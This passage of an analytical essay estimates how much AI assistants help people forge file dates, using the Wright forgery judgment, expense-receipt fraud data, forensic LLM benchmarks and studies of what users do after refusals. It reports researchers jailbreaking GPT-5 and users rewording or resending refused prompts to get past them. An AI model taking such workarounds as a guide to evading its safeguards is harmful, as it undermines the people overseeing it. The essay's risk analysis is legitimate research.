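Wright's lawyers argued that the judge should not find forgery merely because a document contained timestamps, fonts or software versions later than its stated date. Mellor replied that he had not done so, and that the case "might look very different" if there had been only one or two suspect documents with no other signs of forgery. Once he had found many forgeries serving the same purpose, each finding made the next one easier. Conversely, he said, some genuine documents from 2007 or 2008 would have given Wright's explanations more weight. If a tenant had backdated only one letter, the landlord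 would have to prove the backdating from that letter alone, and an innocent explanation would be harder to dismiss.

### New documents after the expert's report

COPA served Madden's first report on 1 September 2023. In about 900 pages, it explained document by document how he had concluded that Wright's evidence was false. Wright therefore had, five months before the trial, the kind of detailed criticism that most forgers never get.

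| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | COPA serves Madden's first report |
| 15 September | Wright, by his account, finds two USB drives in a drawer at home |
| 17–19 September | Wright adds documents to a disk image on one of the drives, with the computer's clock set to October 2007 |
| 13 October | Wright suggests that staff may have altered his original documents and that the drives hold better copies |
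| 17 November–12 December | Wright edits files that he presents as the source of the White Paper |
| 1 December | Wright asks the court to admit the new documents and postpone the trial |
| 5 February 2024 | The trial opens |

COPA alleged that Wright had made the new documents in response to the report. COPA's *Schedule of Dr Wright's Further Forged Documents* lists twenty of them. According to the schedule, all but one were in formats with little or no internal metadata, such as plain text, while his original evidence had included no documents in such formats. COPA asked the judge to infer that Wright had chosen these formats to leave an examiner less metadata to examine.

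The High Court judge agreed, finding in the appendix that the report taught Wright "the pitfalls of documents containing metadata" and that he switched to documents he thought had little or none. Wright's defence, set out in the judgment under *The Forgery Allegations in relation to the Additional Documents*, was that a hacker had tampered with the drive while it was connected to his laptop. Madden accepted that a hacker in control of the laptop could have reached the drive, but the judge rejected Wright's account.

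The timing is slightly less clear than the finding suggests. The appendix dates the White Paper source files to September 2023, but the editing history it relies on records Wright creating the main file as a blank document on 19 November. He opened the account that held the file on 8 August, before the report existed but after COPA had challenged most of his evidence in May. The report may have hastened a change he was already considering.

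### Why the new documents failed too

Wright said the disk image was an exact copy of a computer he had used in 2007 and that nobody had touched it since October of that year. Most of the image was genuine, but the judge accepted COPA's case that Wright had taken a real image of a computer last shut down in July 2007 and added documents to it.

The individual documents contained little metadata, but the disk image that held them contained a great deal. More than 99 per cent of the user documents, over 165,000 files, came from the original owner's account. A different account had added 71 of the new documents, including every one that supported Wright's claim. The image also contained records that only a later version of Windows keeps, and some of them showed edits on 17 September 2023.

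Madden also recovered deleted earlier versions of the image, in which some of the documents had slightly different wording. One document mentioned "the original Bitcoin White Paper" in an earlier version but "the proposed Timecoin system" in the version Wright disclosed. In another, the disclosed version had a question mark in place of the date in a reference to a paper from 2016. These traces would have existed even if the finished text had contained no mistakes.

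Wright claimed that he had written the White Paper in LaTeX, a system that turns plain text with typesetting commands into finished pages, and that only the paper's author could possess the LaTeX source files. Experts for both sides agreed that Satoshi had used OpenOffice, a free word processor. Wright's files required fourteen software packages that nobody could have used in 2009, and when the experts compiled the files with modern software, the result resembled the White Paper but did not match it.

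Wright had also prepared the files on Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor. He said that no metadata existed for them there, but Overleaf had stored his edits. A group of Bitcoin programmers whom he had sued turned the edit history into an animation and showed it in court. It showed him spending more than half an hour adjusting the spacing of a single line to match the original. On 22 November 2023 he typed in a creation date in November 2024, then changed it to the same day in 2006, and later to 24 March 2009, the date of the version he was imitating.

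The email Wright forged during the trial failed in a similar way. He had said that his former solicitors took accounting screenshots before he made some entries in the accounts, but the solicitors told the court that they had received their login details only afterwards. Wright then forged the email to support his version. Madden analysed it in his sixth report, ten days after the date on the email, and the judge called it a particularly outrageous forgery.

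### Did the expert's report help the forger?

The sequence is a rough natural test of whether forensic knowledge helps someone make a false date believable. Wright already claimed to be an expert, and he then received a long report on what had exposed his own files, far more specific than anything a textbook, a forum or an assistant could have told him in advance. His next set of documents failed as completely as the first. In the uplift formula, *d* is the chance that the audience believes the date. For this court, it was close to zero before the report and stayed there.

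The knowledge was still of some use to Wright. When Madden first looked at 97 documents from the drives in December, he found that the vast majority were in formats that gave him little or nothing to analyse. According to the judgment's chapter *The expert evidence on forensic document analysis*, he said clearly that a proper analysis would need an image of the whole drive. COPA had asked for one on 3 October but got it only after the judge ordered Wright to provide it. Wright also withheld the Overleaf history until further applications to the court forced him to disclose it.

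An examiner without a court order would have had only the documents. The contents of some would still have shown that their dates were false. The typesetting files needed software from after 2009, and COPA found three outside specialists who each identified a feature in the new documents that could not date from 2007. Bjarne Stroustrup, who designed the programming language C++, gave evidence about two files of code. But a plain text note with no anachronism might well have gone undetected. The change of format probably made detection slower and more expensive, and it failed to prevent detection because COPA could afford the expense and the judge could compel disclosure.

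Wright's case is good evidence that a forger who knows why one set of forgeries failed can still fail with the next. He solved the problem described in the report but created others that there had been no reason to include in it. However, he is only one forger, so his case doesn't establish how others would fare. He worked quickly, and nobody knows what he would have produced without the report. He also faced an examiner who had already caught him many times and a judge who knew it. The case is much weaker evidence about a forger with one document and an audience that cannot demand to examine the disk.

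### A laboratory in Moscow and a video in California

In *World Anti-Doping Agency v Russian Anti-Doping Agency*, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided in December 2020, the people who altered the records controlled the computers that held them. The World Anti-Doping Agency had required Russia to hand over data from the Moscow anti-doping laboratory, where officials had covered up positive tests. The agency received the data in January 2019, and its investigators concluded that someone had deleted and changed results shortly before the handover and had backdated systems and files to make the data look unchanged since 2015.

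The forgers controlled the laboratory's servers, so they could alter the main record and the dates around it, an advantage no private person has. But a whistleblower had given the agency a 2015 copy of the laboratory's database, and its investigators compared the new database with that copy and with backups they recovered. The arbitrators found that the Russian agency had failed to deliver authentic data. More skill or better advice might have made the 2019 data more internally consistent, but the forgers could not have changed the copy that was already outside Russia.

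The plaintiffs in *Mendones v Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, represented themselves and had none of these resources. They submitted a video that appeared to show a witness giving testimony. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that it was AI-generated. The witness spoke in a flat voice and repeated the same expressions, and the judge also considered the files' metadata. In September 2025 she dismissed the case as a sanction. The dispute was about whether an event had happened, and the date was secondary. The dismissal still shows that metadata can count against a party in a small case without an investigation like COPA's, at least when something else has already made the judge suspicious.

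### The forgeries that never reach a court

All three forgeries failed, and in each case somebody powerful had a reason to investigate. COPA's expert, Madden, wrote six reports. Bird & Bird's *Written judgment delivered in COPA v Wright trial* (2024), a note by COPA's solicitors, puts the trial at six weeks and the judgment at 1,736 paragraphs. COPA pleaded fifty further forgeries after Madden's first report, but Mellor limited it to twenty of them to keep the trial manageable. He later made a general finding that the rest were not authentic either.

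Court records leave out the forgeries that fool everybody, which is why Schneider ran experiments, and they also leave out the many false dates that nobody checks. A landlord who receives a letter, an employer who receives a certificate or a teacher who receives a late essay will rarely pay an expert to examine the file, because the examination could cost more than the dispute is worth. A false date can also deceive people long before anyone examines it. More than four years passed between Wright's email with the bank screenshots and the report that exposed them.

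Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people each send someone a document with a false date. The recipients have experts examine 20 of the documents, and the experts catch 18. Court records would suggest that experts catch 90 per cent of false dates, although they missed or never saw 982 of the 1,000. Some recipients of those 982 will still have disbelieved the dates for ordinary reasons, such as remembering what happened.

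We can use the same numbers to estimate how much advice on evading forensic examination would help forgers. If experts examine 2% of forged documents and detect the false date in 90% of those, they expose 18 forgers in a thousand. Advice that halved the detection rate would reduce that to nine. The advice can't add much when examination is rare, because most of those forgers were already safe with a basic command or no technical change at all. If every forged document were examined, the same advice could raise a forger's chance of escaping detection by up to 45 percentage points. Wright faced certain examination and seems to have gained nothing from such knowledge, but his examiner was unusually thorough.

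Court records can't be used to estimate *e*, because they leave out the documents that nobody questioned. *e* surely rises with the stakes. An expert is far more likely to examine a forged will or a false invention date than a backdated gym cancellation. Those high-stakes forgeries can also do far more damage, so an average over all false dates understates the importance of the few that people examine.

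Many checks fall short of a forensic examination. An employer may open a file's properties and see a creation date later than the date on the page. A landlord may search an inbox for the original message. These checks are free and leave no court record, and either could catch a forger who altered only one date. Wright's case is weak evidence about employers and landlords like these, who would probably have accepted some of the documents that Madden needed a court order to disprove.

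## What does an assistant add beyond the command?

An assistant might warn a user that a file has more than one date, which `touch` doesn't do. An employer who opens the file's properties can catch someone who didn't know this and changed only one. An assistant might also save time, prevent mistakes or do the whole job. But it can be wrong, and its errors are hardest to spot for the people who most need its help.

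### Finding the command and the field

An assistant that supplies only a command saves the user a few minutes. The wedding photographer can copy the pattern from Harvey's home page or get it from an assistant with the folder name already filled in. If the assistant writes a plus sign instead of a minus, pictures that were two hours fast end up four hours fast. The photographer will notice when the album opens, and ExifTool has kept the untouched copies. People notice most command errors this way, because the command fails or the date on the screen is plainly wrong.

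Finding the right field alone is harder, because a manual lists fields by name, which helps only a reader who knows the name. An assistant can start from a description of the problem, as people on the ExifTool forum can, and it answers the same evening.

This help mostly raises *c*, the chance that the person succeeds in changing the date. But it can also raise *d*, the chance that the audience believes the date, if a forger learns from the answer about a record they would otherwise have left unchanged.

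### Making the records agree

Saving time matters more when an assistant helps make other records consistent with the false date, because forgers stop when they run out of time or patience. Suppose a forger has four hours and needs 40 minutes to find and understand each record, then 20 minutes to alter it. They can alter four records, or nine if an assistant cuts the 40 minutes to 5. Altering more records makes the date more believable, although on a running computer each alteration may also leave a new trace.

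Errors in this kind of help are much harder to notice. A forger can see whether a date changed but not whether an examiner would believe it. When the students who altered Albert's computer checked their work, they mostly looked at whether the new value had taken effect. If an assistant tells a forger that five records contain the date when there are really six, the forger will see no sign of the mistake on the screen, and someone who needs this help probably doesn't know enough to spot the omission.

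Advice on evading forensics has the same weakness, but worse, because the only real test of it is an examination, and by then it is too late to correct a mistake. Honest users can catch mistakes more easily. The photographer, for example, knows roughly when the ceremony took place and would notice a wrong date.

### An agent with access to the files

An agent that changes the dates in an invoice, a spreadsheet and an email can read the files back to confirm the changes, which catches many of the errors a person following written advice would make. However, it can't check the recipient's copy of the email.

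Agents also create records of their own. Each command an agent runs may leave a second-order trace, just as it would if a person ran it, and an agent asked to be thorough may run many commands. Companies that host assistants also usually store conversations on their own servers, which creates an outside record containing the request in the forger's own words. ExifTool creates no such record because it never connects to the internet. Asking an assistant could therefore leave the forger worse off than running the command alone if a court can order them to disclose the conversation, but it makes no difference with a landlord who will never see it.

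### What language models know about digital forensics

The quality of an assistant's advice depends partly on what the model knows. *DFIR-Metric* (Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models, first on an exam of 700 multiple-choice questions based on professional certifications and official documentation. Each question was asked three times with the answers in a different order, to expose lucky guesses. GPT-4.1 averaged 92.75 per cent and answered 89 per cent of the questions correctly all three times. Qwen-2.5, which anyone can download, averaged about 90 per cent.

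The models did far worse at practical work. Cherif and colleagues set 150 puzzles, three versions each of 50 problems, in which a model had to analyse logs or decode hidden text without running any code. GPT-4.1 solved 47 of the 150 and got all three versions right for 28 per cent of the problems. It answered every puzzle, so its other 103 answers were wrong. In a final set of about 500 tasks, a model had to write a program that would find certain text in a disk image. No model solved more than five. Many of the programs crashed, some because they relied on a file or software library that did not exist. Others found the right answer but printed it in the wrong format.

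These scores are well over a year old, and Cherif and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested newer models under better conditions. Each of the 11 models worked as an agent on a Linux machine and could run forensic tools, read the output and decide what to try next. They gave the agents 25 security incidents with 229 questions about what had happened. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did best overall, but the best model answered every question correctly in only 8 incidents. On memory dumps and disk images, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 87 per cent in easy cases and 33 per cent in hard ones.

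The incidents came from training websites with published solutions, so Jajodia and colleagues reworded the descriptions and renamed the files to stop the models from remembering the answers. Some scenarios triggered policy errors in GPT-5, and the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's refusals. GPT-5's scores therefore measure what the model could do, not what an ordinary user would have got from it. Both leading models date from 2025, and later ones would probably do better.

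Neither benchmark concentrates on dates. *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset for evaluating LLM-based digital forensic timeline analysis* (Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon, 2025) comes closer, with a method for testing how well a model analyses a timeline of events on a computer. It recommends scoring the answers with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much wording a model's text shares with a reference text. These measures seem a poor fit for dates, because a sentence that gives the wrong hour can share every other word with the correct one and score almost as well.

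Helping a forger succeed is also a different task from answering forensic questions, because a single missed contradiction can expose a forgery. The incidents in the Jajodia benchmark had about nine questions each. A model that answered each question correctly 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get all nine right in only 23 per cent of incidents. Such a model would be useful to an examiner, who can follow up any lead it turns up, but a forger who relied on it to identify nine records would usually miss at least one.

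### Marginal risk and the free-tool objection

The free-tool objection has come up for years in debates about open models, which anyone can download and modify. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging such models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Its six-step analysis can be adapted to file dates.

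| Step | In the case of a false file date |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A particular person, document and audience, such as a tenant who backdates a letter to a landlord |
| Describe the existing risk | Free tools already change most dates, and manuals and forums explain how |
| Describe the existing defences | Outside records, expert examination, and casual checks such as opening a file's properties |
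| Look for evidence of added risk | No direct measurement |
| Ask how easily people could defend against it | The landlord can ask for the original message or have an assistant compare the file's dates |
| State the uncertainties | How often recipients check, and how many of the people asking are dishonest |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers have long had free tools for this and defenders can use the new models too. They found considerable marginal risk for faked sexual images of real people, even though people had been making such images in Photoshop for years. Once someone has adapted an open model to produce images of a particular person, others can use it with far less skill than Photoshop requires.

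So what an assistant adds depends on how many people could already use the older tool well enough to do harm, as well as on whether the tool exists. Using `touch` takes one line and no skill, so a bare command is close to the first example. Help with making all the records of a document's date consistent is more like the second, because few people could compare those records without training.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the tools people already have. The two forensic benchmarks also lack this comparison, since neither includes a person with a search engine.

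### Did AI increase the number of fake receipts?

Expense receipts offer a comparison. Employees could already fake a receipt with free editing software or a website template. *Can you spot a financial fake* (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, cites a 2024 survey in which 24 per cent of employees admitted to expense fraud and another 15 per cent were considering it. Then AI image generators let people get a fake receipt by describing one.

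Most of the figures since then come from AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims. *Expenses fraud* (2025), from the accountancy body ICAEW, repeats AppZen's statement to the Financial Times that AI-made receipts were about 14 per cent of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, up from none in 2024. Accounting Today's *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (2026) reports that they had reached 70.8 per cent of the fakes AppZen flagged by mid-May 2026. Just over a year earlier, at least 95 per cent of the fakes had been made from templates.

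These percentages don't show whether the number of fakes rose. If people kept using templates as before and the AI-made receipts were additional, the total grew to 1/(1 − 0.708), or about 3.4 times what it was, but if every AI-made receipt replaced one made from a template, the total didn't change. AppZen would report 70.8 per cent in both cases. The share could also have risen because the software got better at recognising AI-made images.

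AppZen found 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, claiming $148,143 in total, or about two receipts and $200 per employee. ICAEW also reports that Ramp, another vendor, flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices within 90 days. These figures don't show growth without an earlier count from the same companies. AppZen's co-founder says in CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes are still an extremely small percentage of all receipts. This claim is somewhat credible because a company that sells fraud detection has no obvious reason to understate the problem.

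A third vendor, Emburse, commissioned a survey of employees in the United States and Britain. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports that for every 6 employees who had recreated a lost receipt, 15 had inflated a real expense and 19 had invented a purchase. The minority who recreated receipts made false documents to support what may have been true claims, much as an honest person might restore a date that a computer had lost.

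If AppZen's software is reliable, its figures show that within about 14 months, AI-made receipts overtook templates among the fakes it catches. Forgers may have switched only for convenience. Under the uplift formula, a forger who switches from a template to an image generator and succeeds just as often has gained nothing. AI also saves more work with receipts than with file dates, because an image generator creates the whole document, while an assistant that writes a `touch` command saves the user one line of typing.

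### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

A randomised trial can show whether an assistant makes people more likely to succeed or is only more convenient, by giving an assistant to some people and only the internet to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest published trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Their 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time with the safety filters switched off.

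Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. The difference was not significant. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that fell just short of significance. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner and tended to get further in the other tasks, even when they didn't finish them.

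The low completion rates made a real benefit hard to detect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent to finish without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are consistent with either a modest benefit or no benefit.

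The logs show that the models' mistakes offset some of their help. In a DNA assembly task, models often gave the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. Over the weeks, participants with models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

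The biology trial probably understates how much an assistant would help a forger, because changing a file's date takes no manual skill and an assistant can write a command more easily than it can describe what healthy cells look like. But the trial may overstate the help in another way. A novice whose cells die knows that something went wrong and can try again, while a forger can see whether the date changed but not whether anyone will believe it. The trial is also more than a year old, and both the models and people's skill in using them have changed since.

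### Casual checks

In principle, an assistant's help with consistency should matter most when someone checks the date, but not very carefully. If nobody checks, the bare command is enough. If an expert examines the whole computer, even a forger with good guidance will tend to fail, as Wright did after reading Madden's report. But when an employer just opens the file's properties or a landlord just searches an inbox, one less contradiction might decide whether they believe the date.

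A small model makes the reasoning explicit. Suppose that the forger leaves *n* contradictions, and that the audience notices each one with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The audience believes the date only if it notices none of them, so

*d* = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Let the forger leave four contradictions without an assistant and one with its help. The figures for *q* are invented.

| Audience | *q* | Believes the date without help | Believes it with help | Gain from help |
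|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly looks | 2% | 92% | 98% | 6 points |
| Checks casually | 35% | 18% | 65% | 47 points |
| Examines as an expert | 95% | Almost 0% | 5% | 5 points |

The assistant's help adds little with the first audience and the expert, but a lot with the second audience. The gain with the expert is small only because the forger, even with the assistant's help, leaves one of the four contradictions for the expert to find. If the assistant helped the forger remove all four, every audience would believe the date, and the gain would be 8 points with the first audience, 82 with the second and almost 100 with the expert.

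That assumption seems fair at present when the examiner has the whole computer or an outside record. Wright's disk image and the students' trouble with second-order traces both support it. It is less safe when the examiner receives a single file, because there may be nothing left to find. Experts also vary. In the second conference contest, professional teams under time pressure missed 20 of 54 forgeries, well short of noticing 95 per cent of contradictions.

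Bad advice can also make the gain negative. If an assistant persuades a forger to alter more records and the changes leave six contradictions instead of four, the casual checker's belief falls from 18 to about 8 per cent. A system administrator might catch the error, but the novice, who had the most to gain, probably wouldn't.

The receipt figures give the hypothesis some indirect support at the low end. AppZen's co-founder told CTMfile that employees keep AI-made claims small on purpose to stay under the limits for automatic approval. If he is right, these forgers avoid scrutiny and don't need a receipt that would survive it. No comparable evidence exists for the middle, where the model predicts the largest gain. A receipt may still have to look right to software or a busy manager, so cheap image generators could have helped there too, but AppZen counts only the fakes it catches, not the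 ones that people approve.

Casual checkers can use assistants too. A landlord who doesn't know that a letter has an embedded creation date could upload the file and ask whether its dates agree. If this raised the landlord's chance of noticing each contradiction from 35 to 70 per cent, the forger's gain in the model would fall from 47 points to 29. An assistant may still help the forger more, because the forger knows there is something to hide and the landlord may not think to ask.

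### A trial for file dates

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned forgers to work with or without an assistant, but much of the material for one already exists. *Guidelines and Questionnaires for a User Study on Live Timestamp Tampering* (Vanini, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) provides what other researchers need to repeat the exercise on Albert's computer, including the instructions for reversing the two events, questionnaires for before and after the task, and an interview guide.

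The trial would need three groups:

- people with only the computer and its built-in help;
- people who can also use manuals and search engines, with AI summaries blocked;
- people who have all of this and an assistant that doesn't refuse.

The difference between the second and third groups would measure marginal uplift. The first group would show how much of the help people can already get for free.

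The exercise that Vanini and colleagues designed suits computer science students who have two weeks to work on it. Most people would need a simpler task, such as changing the date of a fictional letter to three months earlier. Using both tasks would show whether an assistant helps more when there are more records to reconcile. The researchers should record separately whether the participant managed to change the date and whether anyone believed it. They could also check the conversations for wrong advice and count how often the participant noticed it.

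Three groups of judges would then test the hypothesis about casual checks. The first would read the letter as a busy landlord might, the second would have ten minutes with the file and an ordinary computer, and the third, made up of forensic examiners, would have the whole disk. None of the judges should know which study group a letter came from. Most of the letters should be genuine, because judges who expect a forgery will look harder than people do in everyday life. The researchers would also need to count how many genuine letters the judges rejected.

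The size of the trial depends on who checks the forgeries. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent in the share of forgeries believed, the researchers would need about 90 people in each group. For a rise from 30 to 40 per cent, they would need about 350. If experts believed 2 per cent of the unaided forgeries and 5 per cent of the assisted ones, they would need nearly 600 per group, more than the biology trial had in total. A trial of practical size could detect a large effect when people check casually, but might easily miss a small one when experts examine the forgeries.

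A trial of false dates would at least be quick. The letter task would take an afternoon instead of eight weeks, so researchers could repeat it when stronger models came out. They would have to be careful about what they published, since a detailed account of the forgeries that passed would show others how to evade forensic checks. Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board to assess the risks of publishing and authorise the release of their results, and researchers testing false dates could do the same.

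## Does a refusal stop anyone?

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to backdate a letter to a landlord, explains why, and gets a refusal. The tenant can reword the request, or open a new conversation and leave out the landlord. Another company's assistant may agree, and so may an open-weight model run at home. The tenant can also find the command through a web search or in the manual that comes with `touch`. Or the tenant may give up, which the uplift formula leaves out.

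One more quantity brings it in. Let *g* be the share of refused forgers who give up. A refusal then prevents

*u* + *g* × P(deception succeeds with the next best source)

In the earlier invented example of a bare command, *u* was 0.012 and the chance of success with the next best source was 0.285. If one forger in five gives up when refused, the refusal lowers the chance of success by 0.012 + 0.2 × 0.285 = 0.069, nearly six times as much as *u* alone. The two terms are equal when *g*, the share who give up, is about 4 per cent. Refusing a bare command therefore does very little unless some people give up. With the fuller help that brought *u* to 0.21, one forger in five giving up adds only 0.057, so most of the effect comes from withholding the help.

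### After the first refusal

Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a model sometimes refuses a prompt and answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment to compare what users did after refusals and after answers in public collections of conversations from 2023 to 2025. For example, one request for a cartoon story appeared word for word in ten conversations with the same model, which refused it nine times. In 7 of the 13 samples large enough for a precise estimate, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six, including the one from GPT-4.1 mini, the newest model, showed no clear effect.

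Across those samples, only about 14 per cent of refused conversations continued (3,046 of 22,242). Of the follow-up messages that contained any text, 58 per cent repeated or reworded the request and 20 per cent tried to trick or pressure the model. Together, these two groups amount to roughly one refused conversation in ten. In one sample, 41 per cent of the follow-ups were empty messages, which make the model reply again. Kireyev spot-checked these and found that the model had often gone on to produce what it had just refused.

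The other 86 per cent didn't all give up. Many users also stop after a helpful answer, and in one GPT-4 Turbo sample only about four in ten continued after the model complied. In these logs, someone who opens a new conversation or goes to a search engine looks the same as someone who gave up.

In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) traced story requests across conversations in one of the same collections. When users reworked an earlier request, they did so in a different conversation 94 per cent of the time, and Kireyev's measure would miss these reworkings. After a model refused a sensitive request, 17 per cent of the prompts that followed repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8 per cent after an answer. For the average user, about 36 per cent of these resends got past the refusal. Among people who tried both, resending worked 28 per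 cent of the time in a new conversation and 7 per cent in the old one.

These users wanted stories, often explicit ones, which no free command can write. Someone who wants to change a file's date can use the manual instead, so they have less reason to argue with an assistant. Their leaving the conversation is therefore even weaker evidence that they gave up.

People sometimes stop when a task becomes tiresome. In the pilot study for *MonitrLLM* (2026), which covered poor answers of every kind, some users abandoned the task, while others changed tools or kept trying. One stopped after a long coding session because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting". People interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) about refusals in mental health conversations felt the model had misjudged them and wanted a chance to clarify what they meant. An assistant that offers this chance will get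 both true and false explanations, which can look identical.

### Asking another assistant

A company can't tell from its own logs whether users switch to another company's assistant, but researchers have measured how often switching would work. *FalseReject* (2025) compared the refusals of seven models on the same prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67 per cent of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77 per cent of those that Claude refused, so switching between them after a refusal would have worked about a quarter to a third of the time.

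Newer models also differ in how often they refuse. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral sentence-completion prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own machine, using harmless prompts that look harmful. Llama 3.1 8B refused 35 per cent of the French prompts about illegal acts, and 62 per cent when an added opening placed the request in a supreme court. Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without the opening. If mentioning a court can nearly double a model's refusals, a user may be able to reduce them by giving less context.

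A model that refuses less isn't necessarily weaker. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found no link between a model's size and how often it refused politically sensitive content, and attributed the differences between models to developers' safety training. Two open-weight models, OLMo 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, refused least.

None of these studies covered file dates. Most assistants will probably give the bare command to anyone who doesn't mention a dishonest purpose, so the tenant could often get it from the same assistant by asking again in a new conversation without giving the reason.

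### Small obstacles that worked

People who could get round an obstacle often don't. The best-known evidence comes from suicide prevention. British homes once used gas that contained carbon monoxide, which suppliers gradually removed during the 1960s. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) examines suicide rates in England and Wales and in Scotland from 1960 to 1971. As the carbon monoxide content fell, suicide by domestic gas fell in every age and sex group. Other methods remained available, yet the total suicide rate in the United Kingdom fell between 1962 and 1971.

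Some people may still have switched methods, since Kreitman also found that suicides by other means generally rose, markedly in some groups. In *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, Kreitman and Platt offered rising unemployment as a different explanation. Its correlation with suicide by other means was 0.88 from 1955 to 1980 and 0.70 from 1964 to 1974. This fits the idea that hardship caused the rise, although two series that both climb for years can correlate strongly without any connection.

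*British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, by the criminologists Clarke and Mayhew (1988), connected this history to crime prevention that works by reducing opportunities. In *Crime as Opportunity*, they then examined Scotland and the Netherlands, where the change in gas supply seemed to have less effect. They compared total suicide rates with the rates for all other methods, and concluded that the rise in other methods coincided with the safer gas but did not result from it. Nobody could run a controlled trial, so this conclusion depends on how well the comparisons rule out people switching methods.

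Criminologists call it displacement when offenders respond to an obstacle by changing their place, time, target or method. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder or riskier. Across 574 checks for side effects, they found displacement in 26 per cent and a fall in crime beyond what the measure targeted in 27 per cent. When displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the reduction in the targeted crime.

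These are percentages of checks, so they don't mean that 26 per cent of the prevented crimes happened elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and readers should treat the figures as a general guide. Criminologists call committing the same offence by another method tactical displacement, and a forger who turns from an assistant to a manual is an example. The Center lists only 49 checks for tactical displacement, which appeared in 11 of them.

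Experiments with online warnings come closer to an assistant's situation. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department register of programme evaluations, covers a trial by Prichard and colleagues (2021) that used a fake website claiming to offer "barely legal" pornography as a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material. Of 419 people who sought the site, 100 saw no warning. The others first saw one of four warnings, about harm to viewers, harm to victims, police tracing or possible illegality. In the unwarned group, 27 per cent left without trying to enter, compared with 38 to 52 per cent in the warned groups. Each group had at most 100 people, so the smallest difference could easily be chance, but the largest is unlikely to be.

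A later trial, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, randomly assigned 474 men aged 18 to 30 to see no warning, a deterrent message or one of two messages about therapy. Three quarters of the men without a warning tried to enter the pornography site, compared with 35 to 47 per cent of those shown a message. The messages were only a sentence or two long, but they deterred many men even though they blocked nothing and similar pornography was a few clicks away.

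### How far the comparison carries

The gas suppliers removed a means of suicide from a great many homes at once. A suicidal crisis can pass before the person finds another means, and some of the alternatives are easier to survive. But an assistant's refusal leaves `touch` on the computer, where it works the same without the assistant's advice. The tenant's motive also lasts longer than a crisis, because the dispute with the landlord will still be there tomorrow. A few forgers do act on impulse, such as a student with an essay due at midnight. A refusal ten minutes before the deadline might outlast that temptation, but the student could find the command in two minutes.

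The crime prevention studies mostly concern offenders who had to do something difficult or risky to get round the obstacle, such as finding a new place or target, whereas the tenant only has to type another question. The benefits of a crime prevention measure can also spread beyond its target. Something similar might happen here if a refusal led a forger to overestimate how often people check dates, but nobody seems to have tested this.

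The warning trials are the best match because people could reach a substitute just as easily. But the researchers recorded only whether people tried to enter the fake site, so they could not tell who went on to another one. Visitors also had little to lose by leaving, whereas the tenant may lose a deposit. Since people could click past the warnings, the trials support giving a warning with the help at least as much as they support refusing.

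Kireyev's results allow a rough estimate if we assume that the whole drop of 3 to 17 percentage points came from people who gave up for good, and that forgers behave like the other users. If forgers would have a 0.285 chance of success with the next best source, their giving up would prevent between one and five deceptions for every hundred forgers refused. For a bare command, the true figure is probably near or below the bottom of that range, because the substitute is so easy to find. More people might give up if they wanted help with consistency, since no one-line command replaces it.

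### Refusing, warning and keeping the original

An assistant could respond to a request for a bare command in at least three ways, and each is likely to affect an undecided person differently from a determined one.

| Response | Someone who hasn't thought it through | Someone set on deceiving |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | May stop, possibly without learning why | Asks again without the reason, or searches |
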